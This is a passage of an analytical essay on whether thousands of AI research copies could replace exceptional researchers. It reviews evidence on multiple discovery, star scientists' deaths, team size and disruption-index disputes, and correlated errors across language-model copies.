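They also had to decide what counted as the same discovery. The blog Isegoria repeats the familiar example of oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele found a year before Joseph Priestley did in 1774. Both men explained the gas with the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release. Antoine Lavoisier recognized it as a new element and used it to explain burning. So one capable chemist could replace another in isolating the gas, but neither Scheele nor Priestley reached Lavoisier's explanation of it.

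Chance alone can produce many multiples. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, and about 80 have three or more. So multiples can be common while more than a third of possible discoveries go unmade. If one person stays away, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody else reaches for the apple they would have chosen.

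With 2,000 pickers, only about 135 apples would remain, and with 10,000 the tree would be almost bare. This supports building a laboratory with 10,000 copies, as long as the copies reach for different apples and every apple is low enough. Copies with the same training may all reach for the same few. If some apples are too high for a good researcher, adding more copies won't get them picked.

A more serious problem is that Leibniz, Hilbert and Wallace, who appear on the lists, were not typical researchers of their time. Their discoveries are evidence that one exceptional person can often replace another, which is a much weaker claim than that competent people can. Multiples give some support to the optimistic view of copying, because they suggest that a discovery one person missed would more likely be made later than never. But copying only good researchers does not give a laboratory another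 exceptional person to make the discovery.

Some scientists think that if one person had not made a discovery, someone else usually would have made it soon afterwards. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022* calls it hard to believe that the double helix would have stayed unknown for more than another year or two. The paper judges its author's own discoveries in the same way. In the 1990s his team found by luck that breast tissue produces PSA, a protein known from prostate cancer, and later sequencing of breast cancer cells made this obvious. His opinion deserves some weight because it plays down his own importance. But laboratories were openly competing to find the double helix, and a discovery depends least on any one person when several laboratories are already working on the question.

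### Ortega's mediocre scientists

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through "the work of men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). Later writers understand the Ortega hypothesis to mean that great advances rest on many modest contributions. If this is true, a laboratory with thousands of ordinary researchers can produce plenty of the modest work that great discoveries need, although somebody may still have to make the discoveries.

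Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, looked at whose work physicists cite. They found that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work on which later discoveries were based. Even minor papers disproportionately cited eminent scientists, so less eminent researchers did not seem to build much on each other's work.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They ranked about 870,000 papers from 2003, and the nearly 10 million references in them, by citation count. If Ortega was right, the most cited papers should refer to moderately cited work as much as ordinary papers do. If the rival "Newton hypothesis" is right, and top researchers build on the work of other top researchers, the most cited papers should refer to highly cited work more than ordinary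 papers do.

The Newton hypothesis did better in all four areas of science. Papers in the top 1 percent cited other top papers more than ordinary papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. The pattern hardly changed when Bornmann and colleagues tested whether authors simply cite whatever is already famous. They repeated the analysis with only references from 2002, which were too recent for the citing authors to know how often others would cite them.

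That check does not rule out every other explanation. Researchers may know from the author's name or the journal that a new paper will be popular. Papers on a fashionable topic also tend to cite each other and collect many citations, however able their authors are. And people cite papers they have not read. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced errors that had spread from one reference list to the next in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself.

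But even perfect citation data would not show what would have happened without the top scientists. Suppose ten people could each solve a problem, and one finishes a month before the others. Later papers cite the winner, and the other nine look unimportant. Citations would be just as concentrated if only the winner could have solved the problem. Merton's theory of multiples and the Newton hypothesis can therefore both be true.

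Citations also miss much of the labour that Ortega may have had in mind. Bornmann and colleagues point out that papers do not cite technical support, and that a notable share of the references in top papers are to medium-impact work. They cannot tell whether the top papers would have been possible without that work. Nintil states the Newton hypothesis more bluntly, as the claim that most science does not matter. But if nobody can tell in advance which attempts will matter, producing a few important papers may require producing many that are forgotten.

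Although the citation tests appear to favour the view that more researchers cannot replace the best ones, they are weak evidence about copies. They rank papers rather than people, and a highly cited paper may come from a large team of good researchers. They do suggest that a laboratory should not expect much from 10,000 copies that each publish minor results for the others to read.

### What happened when star scientists died

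Sudden deaths come closer to an experiment, because they remove a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, at an average age of 57. It followed their co-authors, an average of 47 per star, and compared them with similar scientists whose own star co-author had not died.

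The co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, counting each paper according to the standing of its journal. The drop became clear only three or four years after the death, and they never recovered from it. To find out what the co-authors had lost, Azoulay and colleagues looked at who suffered most:

- Co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost 12 percent.
- Co-authors of the most cited stars lost more than others, while the size of the star's research grants made no such difference.
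- Co-authors in the same institution as the star did no worse than those elsewhere.
- Co-authors whose star had connections to the committees that award government grants did no worse either.

The losses fit a shortage of ideas better than a shortage of money or influence, although a star may also have helped colleagues with journal editors in ways the data do not cover.

A loss of 5 to 8 percent for each of 47 people adds up to the work of two to four average co-authors. This is a crude estimate of what a star contributed through other people, on top of their own papers. It suggests the contribution is real, but a moderate number of good researchers could match it, at least in quantity.

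The study followed only co-authors, so it could not show whether somebody else took the star's place. In a news report on the study, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), the economists suggested that another group might slowly grow as the star's group shrank. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this with 452 deaths, some sudden and some after a long illness. The researchers used a computer program to find papers on the same topics as each star's recent work, which gave them 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost a star and about 31,000 similar ones that had not.

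After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 21 percent fewer papers in the star's subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 9 percent more. Within five years the newcomers had fully made up for the loss. Most had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Their extra papers were also cited unusually often, with 38 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations and hardly any change in the number in the bottom quarter.

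Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist. Very few stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 sat on a grant committee in the last five years of their lives and another three edited a journal. More outsiders entered where the star had been more eminent, and fewer where the star's co-authors had influence over funding or journals.

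So a subfield could lose its star and do at least as well by this measure. There are several reasons not to conclude that stars are unnecessary:

- The newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved from other subfields, whose loss paid for part of the gain.
- Many stars died late in their careers, at a median age of 61, and the subfields that gained most were those where the star's work was already losing momentum. The comparison is with a star's last years, when their greatest discoveries may have been long past.
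- The newcomers did not overturn the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues checked this with the disruption index, a citation measure of whether later work cites a paper in place of its predecessors or along with them.
- The stars belonged to an elite of about 5 percent of life scientists. Most of them were excellent, but few were Einsteins.

In *Lost voices*, the neuroscientist Marder (2015) compares scientists who die young with singers such as Janis Joplin, whose later songs nobody else could have written. Newcomers can fill a subfield with good papers without writing the ones the star would have written, and counts of papers don't measure that loss. Whether the loss matters depends on whether different lines of research eventually reach the same facts. If they do, it may only delay discovery.

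Together the two studies fit the view that some number of competent researchers can substitute for a better one, after a delay of several years while others adapt. A laboratory's copies have no reputation to protect and need not fear a rival, so a famous colleague should not deter them from a topic. They could also learn a new subfield in weeks, where a human newcomer might take years. But the people who revived the subfields were outsiders with different ideas, and a laboratory whose copies all have the same training has no outsiders. To get the same benefit, it would have to train some copies on different material and let them ignore what the others believe.

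### The dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, including some of Germany's most eminent scientists. About 18 percent of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. Some departments lost many people and others none, for reasons that had little to do with how well the departments were doing. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to measure what the remaining scientists had gained from those who left.

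Doctoral students suffered, and History News Network's *Unusual Research Finding From Nazi Policies at Universities* reports that the damage was greatest for those whose supervisors had been highly cited. Waldinger expected established scientists to publish less after losing good colleagues, but according to Clarivate he could not detect any effect within their own departments. An early version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that professors did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. These results agree with the American finding that sharing a building with a star made no difference.

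The departments did decline over a longer period. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing a star did far more damage than losing an ordinary scientist, because stars attract other successful scientists.

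This is evidence that universities find it hard to replace their best people, but little of it applies to copies. A laboratory does not need a famous name to recruit copies or a supervisor to pass on a trained copy's skills. Its best researcher may still attract human colleagues, and the AI may have learned from records of that person's work. If so, losing that person would mostly harm the next generation of copies, which would have fewer examples of excellent work to imitate.

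The dismissals also provide little evidence about whether discoveries would have happened at all without the dismissed scientists. Many of them left their German departments but continued their research in Britain or the United States.

### Olympiad scores and later research

None of these studies directly compares one exceptional person with many good ones. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) comes closer by following 4,710 participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42. All the participants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so the study shows how much small differences matter near the top.

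Each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.3 percent more citations. It was also associated with slightly better odds of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a mark of distinction, or winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. If these effects hold across the whole range of scores, they imply the following for someone with a perfect score.

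| Later achievement | Gain per extra point | Full marks compared with the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 2.6 percent | about 2 times |
| Citations | 4.3 percent | about 3 times |
| Speaking at the Congress | 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1 percent | about 3.6 times |
| Fields Medal | 0.03 percentage points, from an average of 0.2 percent | about 5 times |

The advantage grows with the rarity of the achievement. Agarwal and Gaule found that gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with a mathematics doctorate from a top-ten university.

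On average, 50 graduates of the best universities win as many Fields Medals as one gold medallist, but this ratio may overstate the difference in the value of their work. The medal goes to at most four people every four years, and a competition with so few prizes turns a small lead into a large difference in rewards, as with the salaries of AI researchers. A mathematician who narrowly misses the medal may have done work that is nearly as valuable. Publications and citations suggest a much lower ratio of two or three to one, but they may not fully reflect the value of the rare results that the prizes are meant to recognize.

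Agarwal and Gaulé also found that talent often goes unused. Participants from low-income countries published 34 percent less than participants from rich countries with the same score. They conclude that other mathematicians cannot easily replace this lost work. In their 2019 draft, they went further and described an "irreplaceable ability" to create new ideas, but the abstract of the final version omits this phrase. Neither claim follows directly from the data. They estimated how much more the participants from poorer countries would have published under better conditions, but did not check whether somebody else proved the same theorems. They also did not check whether extra mathematicians would have taken jobs from others, though they raise that possibility.

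The Olympiad study gives the best support here for the view that one exceptional person contributes as much as many good ones, but it also puts a finite number on how many. Part of this evidence may not apply to fast copies, because Olympiad participants have only hours to solve their problems, so a high score partly reflects speed, which the copies already have. However, scores on the hardest problems predicted later success better than scores on the easy ones, and some participants who failed on a hard problem would probably have failed even with another month. The competition also doesn't test the ability to choose a good problem, since the organizers choose all six and already know the answers.

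### Evidence that could separate "later" from "never"

A better historical test would start from individual discoveries instead of cases where several people made the same one. Researchers could search archives for results that their discoverers kept secret or never published, and then record whether anyone else found them, how long it took and how able those people were. Secret government work would be especially useful because outsiders could not have heard of it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found the same method four years later, and GCHQ kept its version secret for another twenty years. A few hundred such cases, including results that nobody found again, would show how common long delays are and whether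 ordinary researchers ever made the same discoveries.

AI allows a more direct test. A developer could train a model only on texts written before a certain date, then ask groups of 10, 100 and 10,000 copies to work on the open questions of the time. If larger groups took less time to make the discoveries that came after that date, the developer could use the times to estimate the rate at which number replaces quality. If every group failed but a more capable model trained on the same texts succeeded, that would be evidence that some discoveries need better researchers. The test would have to cover many discoveries, and the copies would need a way to get experimental results missing from the texts. They would also have to choose their own problems, because asking them for a new theory of gravity would reveal that one was needed, which few physicists had concluded by 1907.

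## Team size and disruptive research

A laboratory with 10,000 copies could put them all on one project or divide them into thousands of small teams. This choice may matter, because several large studies of human scientists have found that small teams open up new directions more often than large ones. Most of this evidence relies on a single citation measure, the disruption index, and researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about what it measures.

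### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017. To score a paper, they divide later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (*i*), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (*j*), and those that cite only the references (*k*). If *n* is the number of papers in each group, the index is

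*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Suppose 50 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 30 cite only the references. The paper's score is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.30. Scores range from −1, when all the later papers cite both, to 1, when they all cite only the paper. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and those with negative scores developmental.

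A 1987 paper by Per Bak and two colleagues introduced self-organized criticality. Its disruption score is 0.86 because later papers mostly cite it without citing earlier work. A 1995 paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Bose and Einstein had predicted 70 years earlier. It scores −0.58 because later papers usually cite it along with earlier work. The 1995 paper has about as many citations as the Bak paper and helped win a Nobel Prize, so a low score does not mean that a paper is unimportant.

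### Small teams and large teams

The best-known result comes from Wu, Wang and Evans's 2019 paper, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and scored those with enough citation data. For software, they counted copying another project's code as a citation. In all three areas, larger teams had lower disruption scores.

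| | Works scored | Fall in average disruption from 1 to 50 team members |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 24.2 million | 70 percentile points |
| Patents | 2.5 million | 30 percentile points |
| Software projects | 26,900 | 50 percentile points |

About 8.6 percent of papers by single authors were in the top 5 percent for disruption, compared with 1.4 percent of papers by ten authors. But papers by large teams were more likely to be among the most cited.

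To check the index against scientists' judgement, Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. The index separated the two groups fairly well. Nobel Prize-winning papers had an average score of 0.10, which is in the top 2 percent.

Small teams might be more disruptive only because they attract different people or work on different subjects. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and also controlled for topic and year. In an early version of their paper, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they calculated that about two thirds of the effect remained when they compared each scientist's own papers, and a little over 60 percent when they also controlled for topic. They acknowledged that a scientist's projects could still differ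 in ways these controls missed.

They also found that small teams more often built on old and little-known work, while large teams built on recent successes, which may explain the difference. People took longer to notice small teams' work, and large teams later developed some of it.

The pattern held in about 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which the database did not cover. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of research an AI laboratory does. In the patent data, disruption fell with team size when Wu and colleagues used citations added by inventors, but rose when they used those added by patent examiners. They preferred the inventors' citations because examiners often cite competing technologies that the invention did not build on.

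The effect looks much smaller in raw scores than in percentiles, because most papers score close to zero and a tiny change can move a paper past millions of others. In the 2017 version, each extra team member lowered the same scientist's score by an average of 0.00018. At that rate, a scientist who moved from a team of ten to working alone would gain about 0.0016, which is less than 2 percent of the average score of a Nobel-winning paper. Even if small teams have an advantage, it is far too small to explain what sets the greatest papers apart.

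### The dispute over team size

*SciSciNet*, a public database for studying science, reproduced the original pattern in 48.6 million publications. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but does not show that the index measures what it should.

The main criticism is that larger teams cite more references, which can lower a paper's score without making its ideas less original. Suppose the paper in the example that scored 0.30 had one more reference, to a well-known work. Ten of the 50 papers that cited only the example paper also cite this work, and so do 100 papers that cited neither the example paper nor its other references. The three numbers become 40, 30 and 130, and the score falls to 0.05.

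In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli analysed 7.8 million papers, controlling for the number of references and citations. With these controls, teams of 25 scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the disruption index than teams of two. Petersen and colleagues regard such a small difference as noise and criticize the original study for using percentiles, which make small differences look large.

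Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, which is too short for work that people are slow to notice. They also found a positive link between team size and disruption with a five-year limit, but the small-team advantage returned when they counted citations for ten years or more. They found the same reversal when they measured the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over five years and then over 20.

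This reply does not address a later analysis by Huang and Xie (2026), *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. When they recalculated the disruption index, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or 30. They acknowledge that deleting references also changes which predecessors a paper appears to have, so the test does not show what causes the difference.

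Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure was also much better than the original index at separating prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones. They add that Nobel-winning papers average 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades.

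Later the same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argued in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure rates almost every important paper as disruptive. Of the 511 Nobel-winning papers they examined, 107 have negative scores on the original index, but 106 of those have positive scores on the new measure. The Bose–Einstein paper, for example, goes from −0.55 in their data to +0.61.

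The problem comes from references with few citations. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and 80 of them also cite its most important predecessor. Another 100 papers cite only the predecessor. The paper then scores (20 − 80)/200, or −0.30, against that predecessor. But it scores at least (80 − 20)/100, or 0.60, against a minor reference that has only 20 citations. If the paper has nine such references, its average across all ten is at least 0.51, even though most later authors treated it as a continuation of earlier work.

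This also weakens Huang and Xie's test with prize-winning papers. Celebrated papers usually have far more citations than most of their references, so the new measure tends to give them high scores whether or not they replaced earlier ideas. Lin and colleagues found that the original index also identified Nobel-winning papers better when they ignored the sign of its scores.

They then compared papers with the same number of references and found that papers by several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5 percent with the lowest scores. This suggests that large teams produce more strongly developmental work, but not that they produce disruptive work less often, because they could produce more of both. Huang and Xie found that the original index falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 entries, while Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend.

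The dispute leaves little support for a confident claim that adding people makes research less original. The original index is biased against larger teams because their reference lists are longer, and the proposed replacement has a serious bias of its own. A laboratory should not base its team sizes on either measure.

### Whether research has become less disruptive

A related argument is that science has hired many more people and become less original. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), which became a widely reported *Nature* paper in 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years. Average scores fell in all fields, most steeply in the early decades, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

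Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline in disruptiveness to missing data in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers that cite those references, so *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such records were more common in earlier years, which raised the early averages. A bug in plotting software had also hidden 972,161 papers with the maximum score from the original study's charts, although the averages still included them.

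When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents only shrank. They also looked up 100 papers that supposedly had no references and found that 93 had some.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the problem was the critics' own database, which included editorials, obituaries and children's books that naturally have no references. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 were also in the database that Park and colleagues had used. That database listed references for 45 of them, and Park and colleagues had excluded the other three from their study. When they removed all papers without references from the critics' data, they still found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

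*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. The critics' title had become more cautious: "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to VUB (2026), the Brussels university where several of them work. But in another statement, VUB still says almost the entire decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline remains large even with the critics' data and methods.

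Besides missing references, the growth of reference lists is also a problem for the index. Petersen and colleagues report that the average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They simulated a growing body of research in which nothing about originality changed, and the index still fell. When they stopped reference lists from growing, the index began to rise.

The study also compared two kinds of paper from the journal *PNAS* that differed mainly in length. The longer papers had 39 percent more references and disruption scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores.

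*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) defends the index against this criticism. It reports that the number of references makes no difference after controlling for how far a paper displaces earlier work and for a "burden factor". But if longer reference lists increase that burden, controlling for it removes the effect that Petersen and colleagues describe.

Park and colleagues have a stronger reply, which uses a version of the index without *n*ₖ, the number that grows most as reference lists lengthen. They compared the real citations with a random rearrangement in which every paper kept the same number of references and citations. The score fell over time in the real data but stayed flat in the rearranged data. Petersen and colleagues object that the modified index is still sensitive to other changes in citation habits, such as authors citing their own earlier papers more often.

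Park and colleagues also point to nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some without using citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, includes the critique by Holst and colleagues because its corrected analysis still shows a statistically significant fall. The number of studies is weaker evidence if many of them share the same index and its weaknesses. Missing references probably explain part of the original decline, and longer reference lists explain some of the rest. It remains unclear how much of the decline is a real loss of originality.

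Even a real decline would not show that the extra researchers were useless. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers, of which 10 are disruptive, and hiring raises the total to 1,000, of which 20 are disruptive. The share has fallen from 10 to 2 percent, but the number of disruptive papers has doubled. For a laboratory that wants a breakthrough, the number matters more than the share, as long as somebody can find the disruptive papers. Park and colleagues also cite studies in which disruption increased in young or fast-changing fields, including AI, so the general trend may not apply to the work the copies would do.

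### What a growing workforce bought

Economists can measure the results of research directly instead of relying on citations. In a 2020 study of research productivity, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because the industry hired more researchers.

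Harder problems and crowding could each have contributed to the 18-fold increase, as they could have to the growth in researchers worldwide. The parallelization exponent, λ, reflects only crowding, so a laboratory cannot calculate it from the increase without separating the two causes.

*Business and entrepreneurship is declining as scholarly field* estimates how the growth of new knowledge in that field depended on the number of researchers and on the knowledge already accumulated. The study measured new knowledge by each year's total disruption score from 1961 to 2018. The coefficient was 0.11 for researchers and −0.23 for accumulated knowledge, so extra people helped a little, but progress became harder as knowledge built up.

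These figures are weak evidence about λ in AI research. They come from only 56 yearly observations of a very different field, and they depend on the disputed index. The relationship also changed during the period, so a single pair of coefficients may not describe it well.

Fast copies would face both problems in quick succession. If they made 30 years of progress in one year, they would also use up 30 years' worth of easier ideas. Their progress could then slow within months, even if no two copies duplicated each other's work. A laboratory might wrongly blame the slowdown on having too many copies. It could test this by varying the number of copies working on problems of similar difficulty.

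### Hierarchy, distance and uneven teams

Teams of the same size can differ in how they share leadership. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, compared flat teams, in which many members help to lead the research, with tall teams, in which a few people lead and the rest support them. The tall teams' work was less novel, built more on existing ideas, and lost influence sooner. Their lead authors published more, but their supporting members published less.

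Some of the apparent effect of team size may therefore come from hierarchy, since a team of 50 is more likely to need managers than a team of three. Xu and colleagues say that the cause remains unclear. A leader with a well-defined plan may hire a hierarchical team because the work is already routine. The result is a reason for the laboratory to be careful about having one copy write a plan for 9,999 assistants. The copies are equally able to lead, and none needs credit to get its next job.

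Distance between team members could also matter. In 2023, Lin, Frey and Wu reported that teams whose members worked further apart produced less disruptive research. Petersen and colleagues object that this study did not control for the number of references or citations. They criticize its comparison of the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which had two authors and six references, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which had more than 200 authors and 452 references. The two papers differ in so many ways that their disruption scores are weak evidence about distance. If remote colleagues do worse because they talk less, copies that share all their notes should not have this problem.

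Teams also differ in how evenly matched their members are. In a 2019 study of 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how many citations each person's work would usually receive and compared this with their teams' results. Teams did better than people working alone, but a team's result was closer to the level of its weaker members than its strongest. It was typically near the harmonic average, which gives low values more weight. If one author's usual level is 90 and the other's is 10, the ordinary average is 50 but the harmonic average is 18.

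By the same formula, a team of one researcher at 90 and nine at 10 would be expected to reach only 11. So a laboratory might do better to let its best researcher work alone or with equals than in a large team with ordinary copies. This is only a pattern in citations, though. Strong researchers may take on weaker partners for minor projects, which would make the partners look more harmful than they are.

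### Copies as thousands of small teams

A large team in these studies is one project with many authors. Ten thousand copies could instead form 2,000 teams of five, each working on its own question without needing to know what the others were doing. Findings about papers with 50 authors would then have little bearing on the laboratory, however many copies it ran.

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, recommends something similar for human science. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he advises funders to act like venture capitalists and pay for "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", most of which he expects to fail.

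Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 researchers and each writes one paper alone. If the original figures hold, 8.6 percent of these papers, or 860, would be among the most disruptive. If the same researchers formed teams of ten and each team wrote one paper in the same time, they would produce 1,000 papers, of which 1.4 percent, or 14, would be among the most disruptive. Teams working ten times as fast would also produce 10,000 papers, but only 140 would be among the most disruptive.

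Much of this advantage would remain even if Huang and Xie are right that larger teams are more disruptive. On their measure, papers by ten or more authors score only about a third higher on average than papers by one author. Unless ten people also finish a project much faster than one, having them work separately gives the laboratory many more attempts, each only slightly less promising. The number of projects could therefore matter more than the disputed effect of team size.

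Some of the reasons large human groups become cautious would not apply to small teams of copies. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need regular successes to keep their funding. A team of five copies has no salaries to pay or reputation to lose, and the laboratory can end the team's project and give the copies another one the same day.

But dividing the copies into teams does not make them independent. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may have favored safe proposals, or the teams may have written safe proposals because they expected reviewers to favor them. A laboratory that approves every project by the same standard could also push 2,000 teams toward safe projects. To avoid this, it would need to let some teams pursue ideas that the others consider poor. Even then, if all the copies think alike, most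 teams might choose the same few questions.

Small teams also have to share the laboratory's chips. Some physics needs a single enormous machine, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and an experiment on a very large AI model may need most of a company's computing power. The laboratory could give each of 2,000 teams enough chips for a small experiment, but not for a large one. Evans's advice is therefore most useful for theory and for ideas that researchers can test with small experiments.

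Small teams also would not give the copies abilities they lack. The comparison of the same scientists in teams of different sizes suggests, at most, that a good researcher does slightly more disruptive work in a smaller team, not that they become as good as the best. Splitting up the copies helps only with insights that a good researcher is capable of having but unlikely to have.

The laboratory would still need large teams to develop what the small ones found. Owen-Smith, who helped to create the index, told The Scientist that science needs both small and large teams. The mix is hard to change in human institutions because people have careers, contracts and specialities. Copies could spend one week in 2,000 separate teams and the next in one large team working on the best result.

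To do that, the laboratory has to know which result is best. Lin, Li and Wu found that other scientists often take a decade or more to recognize small teams' most original work. Fast copies could shorten that wait, except where the follow-up research depends on slow experiments. But a laboratory that picked the best results after a week might abandon the projects that small teams are supposed to make possible.

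## What AI models gain from more copies and more time

More copies give a laboratory more chances at an idea that a good researcher could have but probably would not. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a copy has the right idea once in 1,000 tries. With one try each, a single copy will almost certainly miss it, but 1,000 copies will find it 63 percent of the time, and 5,000 will find it more than 99 percent of the time.

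Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model cannot think of the idea at all, which would make *p* zero. Five thousand copies would then succeed just under 50 percent of the time, and adding more could not raise that above 50 percent. The laboratory also could not tell from a failure whether the idea was impossible for the model or only very unlikely, because even if *p* were one in a million, 5,000 copies would fail 99.5 percent of the time.

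In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the gain from repeated tries with 13 small open-weight models. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34 percent of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right on 54 percent of the problems. On competition mathematics, the share rose from 30 percent with one copy to 47 percent with 30. With more copies, the share of problems solved at least once would approach the share that a single copy has any chance of solving.

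Voting among the copies captured little of this gain. Taking the most common answer from 30 copies worked hardly better than using one copy, because extra votes only make it clearer which answer the model usually gives. A rare correct answer helps only if something, such as a test, can pick it out.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Even copies that work separately do badly on the same questions and tend to err in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked their models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Averaging the copies' answers reduced the error by only about 6 percent. About 87 percent of the squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared on a given question, and averaging cannot remove those.

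A standard formula from survey statistics converts *N* copies with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.2, 10,000 copies are worth just under five independent ones.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents that all read the same evidence. Suppose the errors in the evidence have variance *σ*², each agent's reading adds variance *ν*², and a share *γ* of the reading error is common to all agents. Adding more agents then can't reduce the variance of their combined error below *σ*² + *γν*². Giving the agents different prompts doesn't remove the error they share.

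Combining different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on four sets of estimation questions. Averaging across models shrank their biases by a factor of between 1 and 1.65, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 2.8 to 3.9. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models from different developers to decide how bets on real events had turned out. Accuracy rose by one percentage point, while independent errors would have produced a gain of about nine. The models often failed together because the evidence they had found was ambiguous or misleading.

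Much of this correlation reflects the difficulty of the questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model try to read the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. All three were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Some teammates were harder to read, and this alone was enough to make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be under independence. People also make more mistakes on hard questions, so this kind of correlation is not always a weakness specific to copies.

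Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public benchmarks and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

These studies mostly used questions with a known answer, but a laboratory also needs its copies to have different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and used a program to score how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. In the best-known example, 25 models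 wrote metaphors about time, and nearly all the responses seemed to describe it as either a river or a weaver.

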